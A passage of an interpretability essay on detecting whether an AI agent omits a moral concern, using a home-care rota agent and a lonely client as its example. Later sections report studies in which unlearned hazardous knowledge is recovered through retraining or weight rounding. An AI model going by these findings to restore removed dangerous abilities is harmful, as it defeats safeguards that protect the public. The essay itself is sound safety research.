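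The four points don't form a strict sequence, because a system can have a concern without the matching concept. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* describes the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's view of cases like that of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. On Arpaly's view, a person can deserve credit for responding to the features that make an action right without thinking of them as moral reasons. Similarly, an agent might lengthen the visits of clients who get no phone calls, post or visitors, although no single feature inside it stands for loneliness. Failing to find the concept would therefore not be enough to establish an omission, and the researcher would also have to check the system's choices.

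### Failures that resemble an omission

A wrong concern can shorten visits just as an omission can. Suppose the service measures clients' independence by how few minutes of care they use, and the agent has learned to value a high score. It then shortens Mrs Pruitt's visits to raise her score. A researcher could tell this agent from one that omits loneliness by making carers' time free. The agent that omits loneliness shortens visits only to save time, so it would no longer have a reason to shorten them, while the agent that values independence scores would keep doing so. Removing the bad concern would repair that agent, whereas repairing an omission requires adding a concern.

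Or the agent may lack a fact. Perhaps it gives lonely clients longer visits, but nobody recorded that Mrs Pruitt's husband died. Once a carer adds this to the record, her visit gets longer, and the agent needs no repair. An agent that omits loneliness would not lengthen the visit even with "widowed, lives alone" already in the record.

An agent may also have considered something and judged, sometimes rightly, that it doesn't matter. The service wouldn't want a client's politics to affect the length of her visits, so an agent that knows how she votes and ignores it is working properly. If the agent has instead concluded that company is the family's business and shouldn't count, it lacks a concern that Mrs Pruitt wants it to have, but the lack follows from a belief that the manager can discover and dispute. An agent that has never considered company has no such belief.

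What the philosopher John McDowell called *silencing* is easily confused with indifference. *Virtuous Construal* (Vigani, 2019) defends his claim that a virtuous person sometimes silences a consideration. In Vigani's example, a man drops a hundred-dollar bill without noticing, and the woman behind him picks it up and returns it. On the more common account, she weighs the chance to keep the money against his loss and decides that his loss matters more. On McDowell's account, she knows she could keep the money, but this doesn't operate as a reason for her, so she doesn't weigh the two. Similarly, if the client next door collapses while a home carer is with Mrs Pruitt, a good carer goes at once, without weighing the emergency against half an hour of pleasant conversation.

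Critics find this psychologically unrealistic. Jeffrey Seidman's example is a shopkeeper who could save his business only by acting dishonestly. If losing the shop were no real loss to him, his long struggle to keep it would make no sense, so the critics say that honesty outweighs the loss and doesn't silence it. Vigani answers that silencing applies only where virtue clearly requires something, and that the shopkeeper can still recognise that his life will be worse in other respects. Whoever is right about people, the distinction matters when testing a machine, because outweighing and silencing produce different patterns when someone varies the case. Suppose that company makes no difference to today's plan:

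| Why company makes no difference | The client becomes much lonelier | The competing demand goes away | Someone mentions loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other needs outweigh it | The plan can change | The plan can change | No change |
| An emergency silences it | No change | The plan can change | No change |
| The agent never considers it | No change | No change | The plan can change |
| The agent considers it and gives it no weight | No change | No change | No change |

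Testing a single situation could therefore make a good carer's silencing look like an omission. Mentioning loneliness is also a less clean test than the table implies, because a language model may lengthen the visit after treating the mention as a hint about what the user wants. A change of plan therefore doesn't prove that a dormant concern was already there.

### Never having thought of it

Economists have studied the difference between never considering something and considering it without giving it weight, because people write contracts without foreseeing everything that could go wrong. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of someone who has a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations will rule out the planned driveway. He doesn't know about the regulations, and doesn't know that he doesn't know. Someone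 merely uncertain about the rules could check them or put a clause in the contract. In the same way, an agent that never considers whether Mrs Pruitt is lonely won't ask the carer, as an agent that was unsure could.

Unawareness in this sense is a failure to foresee a possibility, and a question is enough to end it. A doctor fifty years before the paper was unaware of AIDS because she didn't foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know. So asking an agent whether it considers loneliness reveals little about whether it would have done so unasked.

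Unawareness is hard to model mathematically. The usual models of knowledge start from a list of *states*, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. In each state, a person considers some of the states possible and knows whatever is true in all of them. Dekel and colleagues adapt a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog would bark at a human intruder and a cat would howl at a canine one. Neither animal makes a sound. Holmes concludes that there was no intruder, but Watson infers nothing from the silence, so he still considers all three states possible (a human intruder, a canine intruder, or none).

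In the silent state, Watson doesn't know that there was a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know this, because he considers it possible that he is in the state where the dog barks and he does know. He therefore seems unaware of a human intruder, as the modeller intended. But if unawareness means lacking knowledge at every such level, the same model implies that Watson is aware of being unaware of that particular possibility. People can know that there is something they haven't thought of, but not exactly what it is.

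Dekel and colleagues prove that every model of this kind has the problem. They require three things of a person who is unaware of a possibility: he doesn't know it and doesn't know that he doesn't know it, he never knows that he is unaware of it, and he is unaware of his own unawareness.

Suppose that Watson is unaware of the intruder. Nobody can ever know that they are unaware of a particular thing, so the statement "Watson doesn't know that he is unaware of the intruder" is true in every state. But Watson doesn't know that this statement is true, because he is also unaware of his own unawareness. The usual models assume that people know everything that is true in every state, so nobody in those models is ever unaware of anything. If a modeller drops that assumption and keeps only the rule that people know whatever follows from what they know, then Watson knows nothing at all, because a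 statement that is true in every state follows from anything he might know. A second theorem reaches a similar result from a much weaker assumption, that a person who is aware of a statement at least knows trivial truths about it, such as that it implies itself.

Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using the same states as both the modeller's descriptions of how the world might be and the person's own. Someone who is unaware of a possibility ought to have less complete descriptions, in which the possibility is neither true nor false. The paper sketches a model with two kinds of state that meets all three requirements, and Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, developed a general model for several people at once.

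An agent can therefore ignore company in two ways. The description it plans from can give company a weight of zero or leave it out. Either way, the agent produces the same rota, and only an observer whose own description includes company can see what is missing.

### The argument that omissions leave no trace

Interpretability tools find what is present in a network, and an omitted concern isn't present, so the tools can't find it. If this argument is sound, reading a model's internals might reveal a hidden goal but could never reveal that the model lacked boredom.

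The premise about tools is partly right. *Attribution* methods, which are among the most widely used, score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. Such a method might highlight "tablets at eight" and the length of the lane in Mrs Pruitt's record, but it can't highlight anything that isn't there. Other methods search for the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, so they also look for what the neuron responds to.

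But the record does contain the line "widowed, lives alone", so a score near zero for that line is a result. The edited records give a stronger one. Suppose that, across the 400 pairs, changing how much company clients have alters the average visit by a tenth of a minute, while adding diabetes to a record lengthens it by nine minutes. The diabetes result shows that the method can detect an effect, so the tenth of a minute is evidence about the agent. Similarly, a doctor learns something about a patient by finding no measles antibodies in their blood. How informative a null result is depends on how reliably the test detects real effects.

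The premise about omissions is also true only in the narrow sense that no component of the network is the missing concern. Every weight in the network can be examined, and together the weights determine how the plan responds to each part of the record. If the plan doesn't vary with loneliness, that is as much a property of the network as the plan's sensitivity to tablets.

The evidence a researcher could find depends on where the concern fails. If the concept is active but doesn't affect the choice, intervening on the loneliness feature will leave the plan unchanged. If the situation doesn't activate the concept, the feature will be active when the model writes about old age but inactive when it draws up rotas. If the model lacks the concept, the only evidence will be a failed search for the feature, which is weak because, as with refusal, the dictionary may lack a good entry for a concept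 the model has.

An omission can also leave traces outside the network. A manager could see that ninety clients lost their long visits in the same month. But that evidence appears after the harm, and the manager has to be checking visit lengths, not just the medicine chart.

The argument overlooks the researcher's expectations, and it is wrong whenever somebody expects to find the missing concern. Holmes and Watson both know the dog was silent, but Holmes learns something from this because he knows the dog would have barked at a stranger. Similarly, a researcher who expects a good carer to respond to loneliness learns something when she checks and finds the plan unchanged.

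It still holds where nobody has the expectation. A researcher without one could test every item in the records and list those that have no effect on the plan. But the list would be very long, because most items shouldn't affect the plan. It would include the colour of the carers' cars, the typeface of the referral letter and the client's middle name. Loneliness would be one entry among thousands, and somebody would have to recognise it as the one that matters. Tsu's shoelaces make this harder, because an entry that can safely be ignored in nearly every case may matter a great deal in one. A consideration that nobody recorded, such as whether a client dreads being washed by strangers, wouldn't be on the list at all.

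Dekel and colleagues allow that a person may know they are unaware of something without knowing what it is. Researchers examining a model's values are in that position. They can be confident that their own list of considerations is incomplete, and look elsewhere for others the model should have, such as in other people's checklists or the behaviour of other models. If all of those sources omit the same consideration, nobody will think to test for it.

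### Neurons that respond to something missing

A network can also respond to something's absence, and this is easy to confuse with an omission. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call this an *encoded absence* in *What is Missing?*. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given context if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron that helps recognise Irish setters might respond to a setter's snout and also be suppressed by the snouts of other breeds.

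In the simplest mechanism, the neuron has a negative connection to another neuron that detects the concept, and a source of positive activation for that connection to reduce. Suppose a neuron in the home-care agent starts from a constant 2 and subtracts the strength of a feature for regular visitors. Mrs Pruitt's record mentions no visitors, so the neuron's activation is 2. If the record instead mentioned a daughter who visits every day, and the visitor feature had a strength of 2, the activation would be 0. The positive activation can also come from another concept or from an average over the previous layer.

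The usual methods miss the negative connection. A picture of an Irish setter contains no spaniel snout, so attribution on that picture can't reveal that a spaniel snout would have lowered the score. Searching for the input that activates the neuron most will produce an image without a spaniel. Hesse and colleagues therefore add two methods. *Non-target attribution* runs attribution for one class's output on pictures of other classes, so it can show that the snout in a spaniel picture lowers the "Irish setter" score. *Feature visualisation through minimisation* searches for the input that lowers the neuron's activation the most.

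They first tested the methods on networks small enough to understand completely. One network learned to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel. Its "no green pixel" output had a positive connection to a detector for red and blue and a negative connection to a detector for green. Standard attribution highlighted only the non-green pixels, while non-target attribution marked the green pixel as evidence against that output.

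For a more realistic test, they used three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They studied the neurons or channels in the final layer before the classification. A channel is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. For each neuron or channel, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. In a network called VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with the patch that activated the channel least. In ResNet-50, the corresponding averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. In a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the patch that activated the neuron least lowered the activation by 0.10, and a random patch lowered it by 0.04.

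These figures show that many channels have inputs that suppress them well beyond the disturbance any pasted patch causes, but not what the suppressing patches mean. Hesse and colleagues found that channels important for recognising one class often encoded the absence of features from closely related classes, as with a Border Collie channel suppressed by features of Leonbergers. They give three examples and describe the analysis as qualitative.

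Their other experiment shows that a network can rely on the absence of something even after researchers have stopped it relying on its presence. They trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. Without correction, the classifier got 51 per cent right on test images without patches, calling almost everything malignant. A standard correction, which penalises a network during training for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign, raised this to 77 per cent. But when the researchers put patches beside the malignant lesions, the corrected classifier recognised only 17 per cent of them, apparently because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer. Penalising the network for using either the patch or its absence as evidence raised that figure to 43 per cent, and accuracy on images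 without patches reached 81 per cent, the same as for a network trained without the bias. Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removed the bias, but some of it seems to have remained, since the same classifier recognised 88 per cent of malignant lesions when there was no patch.

The experiments cover only image classifiers, and Hesse and colleagues leave language models to future work. They also caution that attribution is noisy, so a negative score doesn't guarantee an encoded absence.

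An encoded absence is the opposite of an omission. A neuron that encodes the absence of visitors activates differently depending on whether the client has visitors, and if that difference affects the plan, the agent has a concern. When an agent omits loneliness, its plan is the same whether or not the client has visitors. But attribution on a single record can make the two look alike. Suppose the agent gives longer visits to clients whose records mention no visitors. Mrs Pruitt's record has no line about visitors to highlight, so a researcher might conclude that the agent ignores her isolation. Running attribution on the record of the client whose daughter comes every day would correct the mistake, because the line about the daughter would count against a long visit.

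The sign of the score matters too. If the words "feels lonely" count in favour of a long visit, the agent has the concern that clients want. If they count against one, perhaps because lonely clients keep the carers talking and delay the round, the agent has a wrong concern. Hesse and colleagues point out that many attribution methods report only the size of a score, so these two agents would get the same result.

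## Whether the concept is in the model, and what a failed search shows

The earliest way a concern can fail is for the model to have no concept of the thing at all. For an agent built on a language model, this is the least likely explanation of Mrs Pruitt's short visits. Such a model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing, which often describes lonely people, in novels, advice columns and letters from widows. A model that couldn't tell a lonely letter from a contented one would predict both badly. So it learns about loneliness without being taught separately, as it does about grief, fairness, embarrassment and most other things that people often write about.

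But a model may lack a concept that hardly anyone has written about. Suppose that in Mrs Pruitt's valley, leaving the porch light on in the morning means you would like a neighbour to call. An agent reading a carer's note about the light would probably treat it as an issue of electricity use.

### Understanding values and caring about them

Some older warnings about AI seem to have assumed that machines would lack even common concepts. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre. The wish leaves out keeping her alive and unburnt, so a genie can grant it by throwing her out of the building. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gave a similar example of an omission in a 2017 talk, using the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the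 room. Soares said that Mickey's objective "left out a bunch of other terms Mickey cares about".

Language models don't usually behave like the genie or the broom. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) concluded from this that MIRI's writers should think alignment is easier than they once thought. He separates the problem of producing a function that scores outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would from the problem of getting an AI to pursue high scores, and he quotes MIRI's writers to show that they expected both to be hard. Barnett argues that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released that year, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as reliably as an average person, and would do so for anyone who asked. He thinks this openness matters because a system that merely understood people's values could lie about them or stay silent. He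 doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

Yudkowsky has since added a note to his essay objecting to people who cite it as proof that he expected machines to have trouble understanding human values. He writes that the essay is about the complexity of what an AI would have to *want*. A genie that could describe everything a son feels about his mother would still throw her out of the building if its only goal were to increase her distance from it. Barnett agrees that an AI could understand human values without caring about them, so Yudkowsky's note responds to a cruder claim than Barnett's.

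People still disagree about how much it helps to have a judge of outcomes that anyone can consult. Barnett's standard is the judgement of an average person, and he considers a higher one unreasonable. But somebody still has to get a powerful system to act on the judge's verdicts, and an average person's judgement is a slightly wrong measure, so the extremal Goodhart problem applies to it too. "Human values" can also mean either what people say when asked or what they would conclude after long reflection, and a language model's answers are better evidence of what people say.

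Barnett's point about the concept and Yudkowsky's point about the concern both hold when looking for omissions. If the manager asked the home-care agent whether some of the ninety clients might be lonely after losing their long visits, it would almost certainly say yes, and probably name Mrs Pruitt. Finding a loneliness concept in its model would therefore be unsurprising, and would be little evidence that the agent considers loneliness when it plans. Failing to find one would be surprising, and the researcher would have to decide whether to believe the result.

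### When finding nothing is evidence

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors against reading too much into trials that find no difference between treatments. One trial compared a drug, octreotide, with a procedure called sclerotherapy in patients bleeding from swollen veins. It had 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that 1,800 were needed, so it had only a 5 per cent chance of a statistically significant result even if one treatment was better by a clinically worthwhile amount. The investigators found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, though their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

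The title of that article is too strong if taken literally. A null result is evidence of absence whenever it is more likely if the thing is absent than if it is present, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. The octreotide trial was so weak that this ratio was about 1. At the conventional significance threshold, two equally good treatments will appear to differ about 5 per cent of the time, so the trial had a 95 per cent chance of finding no significant difference if the treatments were equal, and the same chance if one was better.

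Suppose a researcher searches a model for 200 concepts, of which 20 are missing. Her method detects 80 per cent of the concepts that are present and wrongly reports finding 5 per cent of those that are missing. It therefore detects 144 of the 180 concepts in the model and misses 36. It wrongly reports finding 1 of the 20 missing concepts and returns a null result for the other 19. Of the 55 null results, only 19, or about 35 per cent, are for concepts that are missing.

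Each null is still evidence that a concept is missing, because a missing concept is 4.75 times as likely as a present one to produce a null (95 per cent against 20 per cent). A null raises the probability of absence from 10 per cent to 35 per cent. But someone who reported all 55 nulls as gaps in the model would be wrong about most of them. At a detection rate of 99 per cent, the method would miss only about 2 of the 180 present concepts, and about 91 per cent of the nulls would be true absences.

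The result also depends on how many concepts are missing. The table gives the same calculation for a model that lacks 20 of the 200 concepts and for one that lacks only 2, which might be more realistic for common concepts in a large language model.

| Detection rate | Nulls, if 20 are missing | True absences among them | Nulls, if 2 are missing | True absences among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91 | 21% | 81 | 2% |
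| 80% | 55 | 35% | 42 | 5% |
| 95% | 28 | 68% | 12 | 16% |
| 99% | 21 | 91% | 4 | 49% |

When only 2 concepts are missing, even a search that finds 99 per cent of the concepts present gives null results that are about as likely to be wrong as right. So a researcher who finds no loneliness feature in a language model should first suspect that her search missed it. The same result is more credible for software trained only on rotas.

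Searching again by another method helps if the two methods fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose both have the original error rates, and a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. In the model that lacks 20 concepts, both methods would miss about 7 of the 180 that are present and correctly find nothing for about 18 of the 20 that aren't. About 71 per cent of the concepts that neither method found would then be absent, up from 35 per cent after one search. If both methods fail on the same concepts, the second search adds almost no information.

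Researchers can also learn more from weak tests by pooling the data than by counting how many tests succeeded. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect on deaths, but pooling all the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22 per cent. A researcher with two dozen small, noisy tests for a concept should likewise pool the measurements before concluding from nineteen failures and five successes that the concept is absent.

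### Concepts that a dictionary leaves out

The best-known failed search of this kind is in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which describes sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the boroughs of London when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in the largest autoencoder's dictionary of 34 million features. Someone who treated the dictionary as a list of what the model knew would have wrongly concluded that it did not know the other 40 per cent. Their detection rate for this kind of concept would have been about 60 per cent, as shown in the top row of the table.

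*Lurking in the Noise*, a short essay on interpretability, illustrates the same mistake with a story about a biologist who wants to sterilise a dangerous bacterium. She tests every protein it makes and finds some that respond to cold, acid and dryness but none that respond to heat, so she heats everything to 40 °C. The bacterium survives because its heat sensor is a folded piece of RNA, which she had modelled only as a carrier of instructions for making proteins. Her model had explained about 90 per cent of the variation in how much protein each piece of RNA produced, and she had taken the rest for noise. A sparse autoencoder also leaves part of the activations unexplained, and a concept missing from its features may be represented there.

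*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) helps to predict which concepts a dictionary will leave out. The paper assumes that each activation pattern is a sum of a few basic directions, one for each concept in the text. It proves that, if no two concepts always occur together, a dictionary too small for all the concepts will still recover the most common ones. The dictionary recovers any concept that occurs more often, by some fixed factor, than all the concepts beyond its capacity combined.

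Suppose a dictionary has room for three concepts, and the texts used to train it mention tablets 60 per cent of the time, meals 50 per cent, falls 40 per cent, loneliness 3 per cent and porch lights 1 per cent. The frequencies of the two concepts that don't fit add up to 4 per cent. Falls are ten times as common as that, so the theorem guarantees a feature for tablets, meals and falls as long as the fixed factor is no more than ten, but it guarantees nothing for loneliness. If the researcher instead trained the dictionary on clients' letters to their families, in which loneliness came up half the time, loneliness would be among the first concepts to get a feature.

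The relevant frequency is therefore how often the concept appears in the text used to train the dictionary, and the researcher can choose that text. This fits the refusal example, in which autoencoders trained on chat did better. A concept that is rare everywhere, such as the porch light, remains hard to find.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison but don't write text. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in every larger one, and more common features were more likely to have one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. These results suggest that dictionaries find something stable in a model, although about 30 per cent of the features lacked a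 consistent match even when the data stayed the same. The figures may not carry over to models that write text.

Searching a larger dictionary isn't always better, because broad features can split into narrower ones as a dictionary grows. In one of the tests, recovery of a feature for words beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionaries grew from small to medium, then improved at the largest sizes. Apparently, narrower features for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap" were responding to some of those words instead. Loneliness might similarly split into features for widowhood, homesickness and children with no friends, so that no single feature responds to all lonely people. Peng and colleagues found that the dip went away when the smaller dictionaries could use more features at a time, so the researcher should vary that setting as well as dictionary size before reporting a null result.

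### Different dictionaries for the same model

Two dictionaries of the same model often differ, so searching several might raise the detection rate. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. An older autoencoder design was more consistent between runs than a newer one, even when equally few features were active at a time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be taken for a complete list of what the model uses.

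The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on activations from 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) with ones trained on 500 million. The dictionaries trained on less data reconstructed the activations nearly as well. But on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, only 2 per cent of the features learned from 5 million tokens strictly matched a feature in the 500-million-token dictionary, compared with 29 per cent of those learned from 50 million. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary contains a particular feature.

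But dictionaries can capture the same concept even when their features don't match. Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether a single feature could pick out a concept chosen in advance, and the dictionaries trained on less data did about as well as the reference, sometimes better. So the instability is a bigger problem for listing everything in a model than for looking up one concept, such as loneliness. The benchmark contains common concepts, such as people's professions and the topics of news stories, and its results may not extend to rare ones.

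If each dictionary found 60 per cent of the boroughs and their misses were independent, three dictionaries together would find about 94 per cent. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that the misses will overlap, because dictionaries trained on the same text all omit the rarest concepts first. Three dictionaries each trained on a different kind of text should therefore find more concepts than three that differ only in their random initialization.

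Some concepts may not be single directions, in which case searching for one feature is the wrong approach. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts that vary continuously, such as age, temperature and colour, in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for different values of one concept lie along a curve or curved surface, called a *manifold*. Days of the week, for example, form a loop. When the researchers gradually moved the activations from the position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's output also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

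An autoencoder can represent such a curve with a small group of features that are active along its whole length, or with many features that each respond to one stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries mix the two, so the curve is rarely visible in any one feature. If the model represents loneliness as it does temperature, by degree, one feature might respond to mild isolation, another to years without a visitor, and several more to overlapping stretches in between. A researcher who tested each feature against all the records of lonely clients would find that each missed most of them. Bhalla and colleagues suggest searching for groups of features that tend to be active together, or that tend to exclude one another.

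They also think curved concepts explain much of the disagreement between dictionaries, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve into stretches. Peng and colleagues' theory treats every concept as a single direction, and its predictions held fairly well, so both accounts may be right about different concepts. There is no direct evidence yet about which account describes moral concepts.

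### Probes that succeed too easily

A probe avoids some of these problems because the researcher chooses which concept to look for. It can read a concept from all the activations together, whether or not any dictionary has an entry for it. Its usual fault is false positives, where it appears to find a concept the model doesn't have. With enough flexibility and examples, a probe can learn the concept itself from other information in the activations.

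*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check for this. A *control task* uses the same inputs as the real task, but with invented labels that the probe can learn only by memorising. One control task gave each word a random grammatical category, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the invented ones. Probes that were popular at the time were not selective when applied to the language model ELMo.

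The home-care researcher could toss a coin for each street the service visits and label everyone on it "lonely" or "not lonely" accordingly. She would train a probe on these labels just as on the real ones, and test it on other clients from the same streets. If the probe got 92 per cent right on the real labels and 90 per cent on the invented ones, it could evidently memorise almost anything, and she would learn little about the model from its success on the real labels. If it got 92 per cent and 55 per cent, more of its accuracy on the real labels would have to come from the model's activations.

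Passing this check still doesn't show that the model uses the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could read linguistic properties from the models' activations even when those properties didn't help with the task. A network can carry information simply because it came with the input words, just as the agent's software stores the client's middle name.

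In the 200-concept example, suppose a probe finds 99 per cent of the concepts that are present but also reports 60 per cent of the missing ones as present. It would return about 10 nulls, of which 8 would be true absences, so its nulls would be quite trustworthy. But it would wrongly report the other 12 missing concepts as present. The probe tends to overlook omissions, whereas the dictionary search tends to report omissions that aren't there, so it makes sense to report both error rates for each method.

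### Testing the search on known cases

The simplest way to estimate a detection rate is to search for concepts that the model is known to have. With a language model, a researcher can check by asking it, as Templeton and colleagues did with the boroughs. She needs many of these controls, because a method that finds 20 out of 20 gives her 95 per cent confidence only that its detection rate is above about 86 per cent. At a rate of 86 per cent, more than half of the null results for the model that lacks 20 concepts would still be wrong. To show with the same confidence that the rate is above 99 per cent, the method would have to find about 300 out of 300.

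The controls should also resemble the target. Finding "tablets" every time doesn't show that a method would find loneliness, which is more abstract and may come in degrees. A better set would include embarrassment, homesickness, boredom and pride, along with some concepts about as rare as loneliness in the dictionary's training text.

Searching a model's internals for a common concept is often unnecessary when the model can hold a conversation, because asking it can show whether it has the concept. If a model writes an essay on isolation in old age, that is much stronger evidence that it has the concept of loneliness than a failed feature search is that it doesn't. The search is more useful for systems that can't converse, such as planning software, and for models whose answers might hide a concept they have. A researcher also has to find a loneliness feature before she can test the effect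 of turning it up or down.

Measuring how often a method reports a concept that isn't there requires a model known to lack that concept. Researchers can create one by deliberately leaving out or removing the concept, which is called a *planted omission*. One way to do this is *unlearning*, in which developers train a finished model further to remove some body of knowledge, usually because it is dangerous. Unlearning takes little compute, but several studies have found that much of the knowledge stays in the model.

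Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave an attacker some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed. The attacker trained the model on those facts, then tested it on others from the same set that nobody could have guessed from the first group. The model recovered 88 per cent of its pre-unlearning accuracy. The extra training couldn't have taught it the tested facts, so they must still have been in its weights.

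The knowledge can also be recovered without using the removed facts. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, took models treated with a leading unlearning method and brought back most of the hazardous abilities by training them further on ten unrelated examples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, only rounded the weights to lower precision. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept on average 21 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after rounding. These methods change the weights only slightly, and rounding can erase the change.

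These results make an unlearned model a bad standard for measuring false reports. If a researcher unlearns 20 concepts and her method still finds 15 of them, she might conclude that it invents concepts, even though it correctly detected knowledge that the model could no longer easily express. Deeb and Roger also warn that tests make unlearning look more effective than it is when developers first add the facts through a short extra round of training and then unlearn them. Such knowledge seems to be easier to remove than knowledge from the original training, which is where a model would have learned about loneliness.

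Filtering the training data requires training a new model from scratch, but the result is closer to a real absence. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards applied after training had withstood. The models showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

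Filtering out a moral concept would be much harder than filtering out texts about dangerous viruses, which are a small and fairly recognisable part of human writing. Loneliness appears in most fiction and a great deal of ordinary correspondence, and deleting every text that contains the word would leave the widows' letters that never use it. A researcher could more easily create a known omission with an invented concept, such as the porch-light custom. She could write thousands of stories that include it, add them to the training data of one small model but not another, and check that her search finds the concept only in the first.

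The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use the dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. This is a weakness in a safeguard against misuse, but it is encouraging for fixing an omission. If the home-care agent lacks only the concept of the porch light, one sentence from a carer explaining the custom may be enough for it to understand the next note that mentions one.

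## Whether the concern comes to mind and changes the choice

Once a carer has explained the porch-light custom, the home-care agent has the concept, but it may still not think of it while drawing up the rota. A model can also fail to think of concepts it learned in training. To find out whether loneliness affects the agent's planning, a researcher can read which concepts are active while the agent decides, or change a fact that bears on loneliness and see whether the decision changes. Changing a fact gives better evidence of what the agent does, and reading the active concepts helps explain why.

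### Reading the concepts that are active

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, a method for listing the words a model is ready to output at each point in its processing, whether or not it ever outputs them. The paper studies Anthropic's Claude models.

For each layer of the network, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would change the model's score for every word in its vocabulary, both at that point in the text and at later points. They average the results over a thousand texts, because in any one text a pattern of activations might push the model towards a word for reasons peculiar to that text. The average keeps the patterns that generally make the model more likely to say the word, which gives one direction in the activations for each word. To read the model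 at a given moment, the researchers measure how strongly its activations point in each direction and list the words with the highest scores.

If the agent registers Mrs Pruitt's isolation as it reads her record, "alone" or "lonely" might appear in this list, even though the rota contains only names and times. The lists seem to show concepts the model is using. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answered 8, and the readout contained "spider", which appeared in neither the sentence nor the answer. After they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unspoken step like this, the swap produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

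They call the part of the activations that a few of these directions can account for the *J-space*. About 25 directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The space has limited capacity. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, the readout contained only about six of the words read so far at any point. When colours followed a list of eight animals, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

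If planning works the same way, the agent could notice Mrs Pruitt's isolation while reading her record, then lose track of it while working through the tablets, meals and travel for ninety other clients. This is only a guess, but it affects where a researcher should look. A readout at the word "widowed" shows whether the agent noticed her isolation, and a readout where the agent writes down the length of her visit shows whether the concept is still active when it could affect the decision.

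### When a concept doesn't appear

The agent might respond to loneliness even if "lonely" never appears in the readout, because models use some information without it entering the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue passages whose lines all broke at about the same width. The model broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have been tracking their length, yet no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that well-practised tasks can bypass the J-space. An agent that had drawn up many rotas in training might respond to isolation in the same way.

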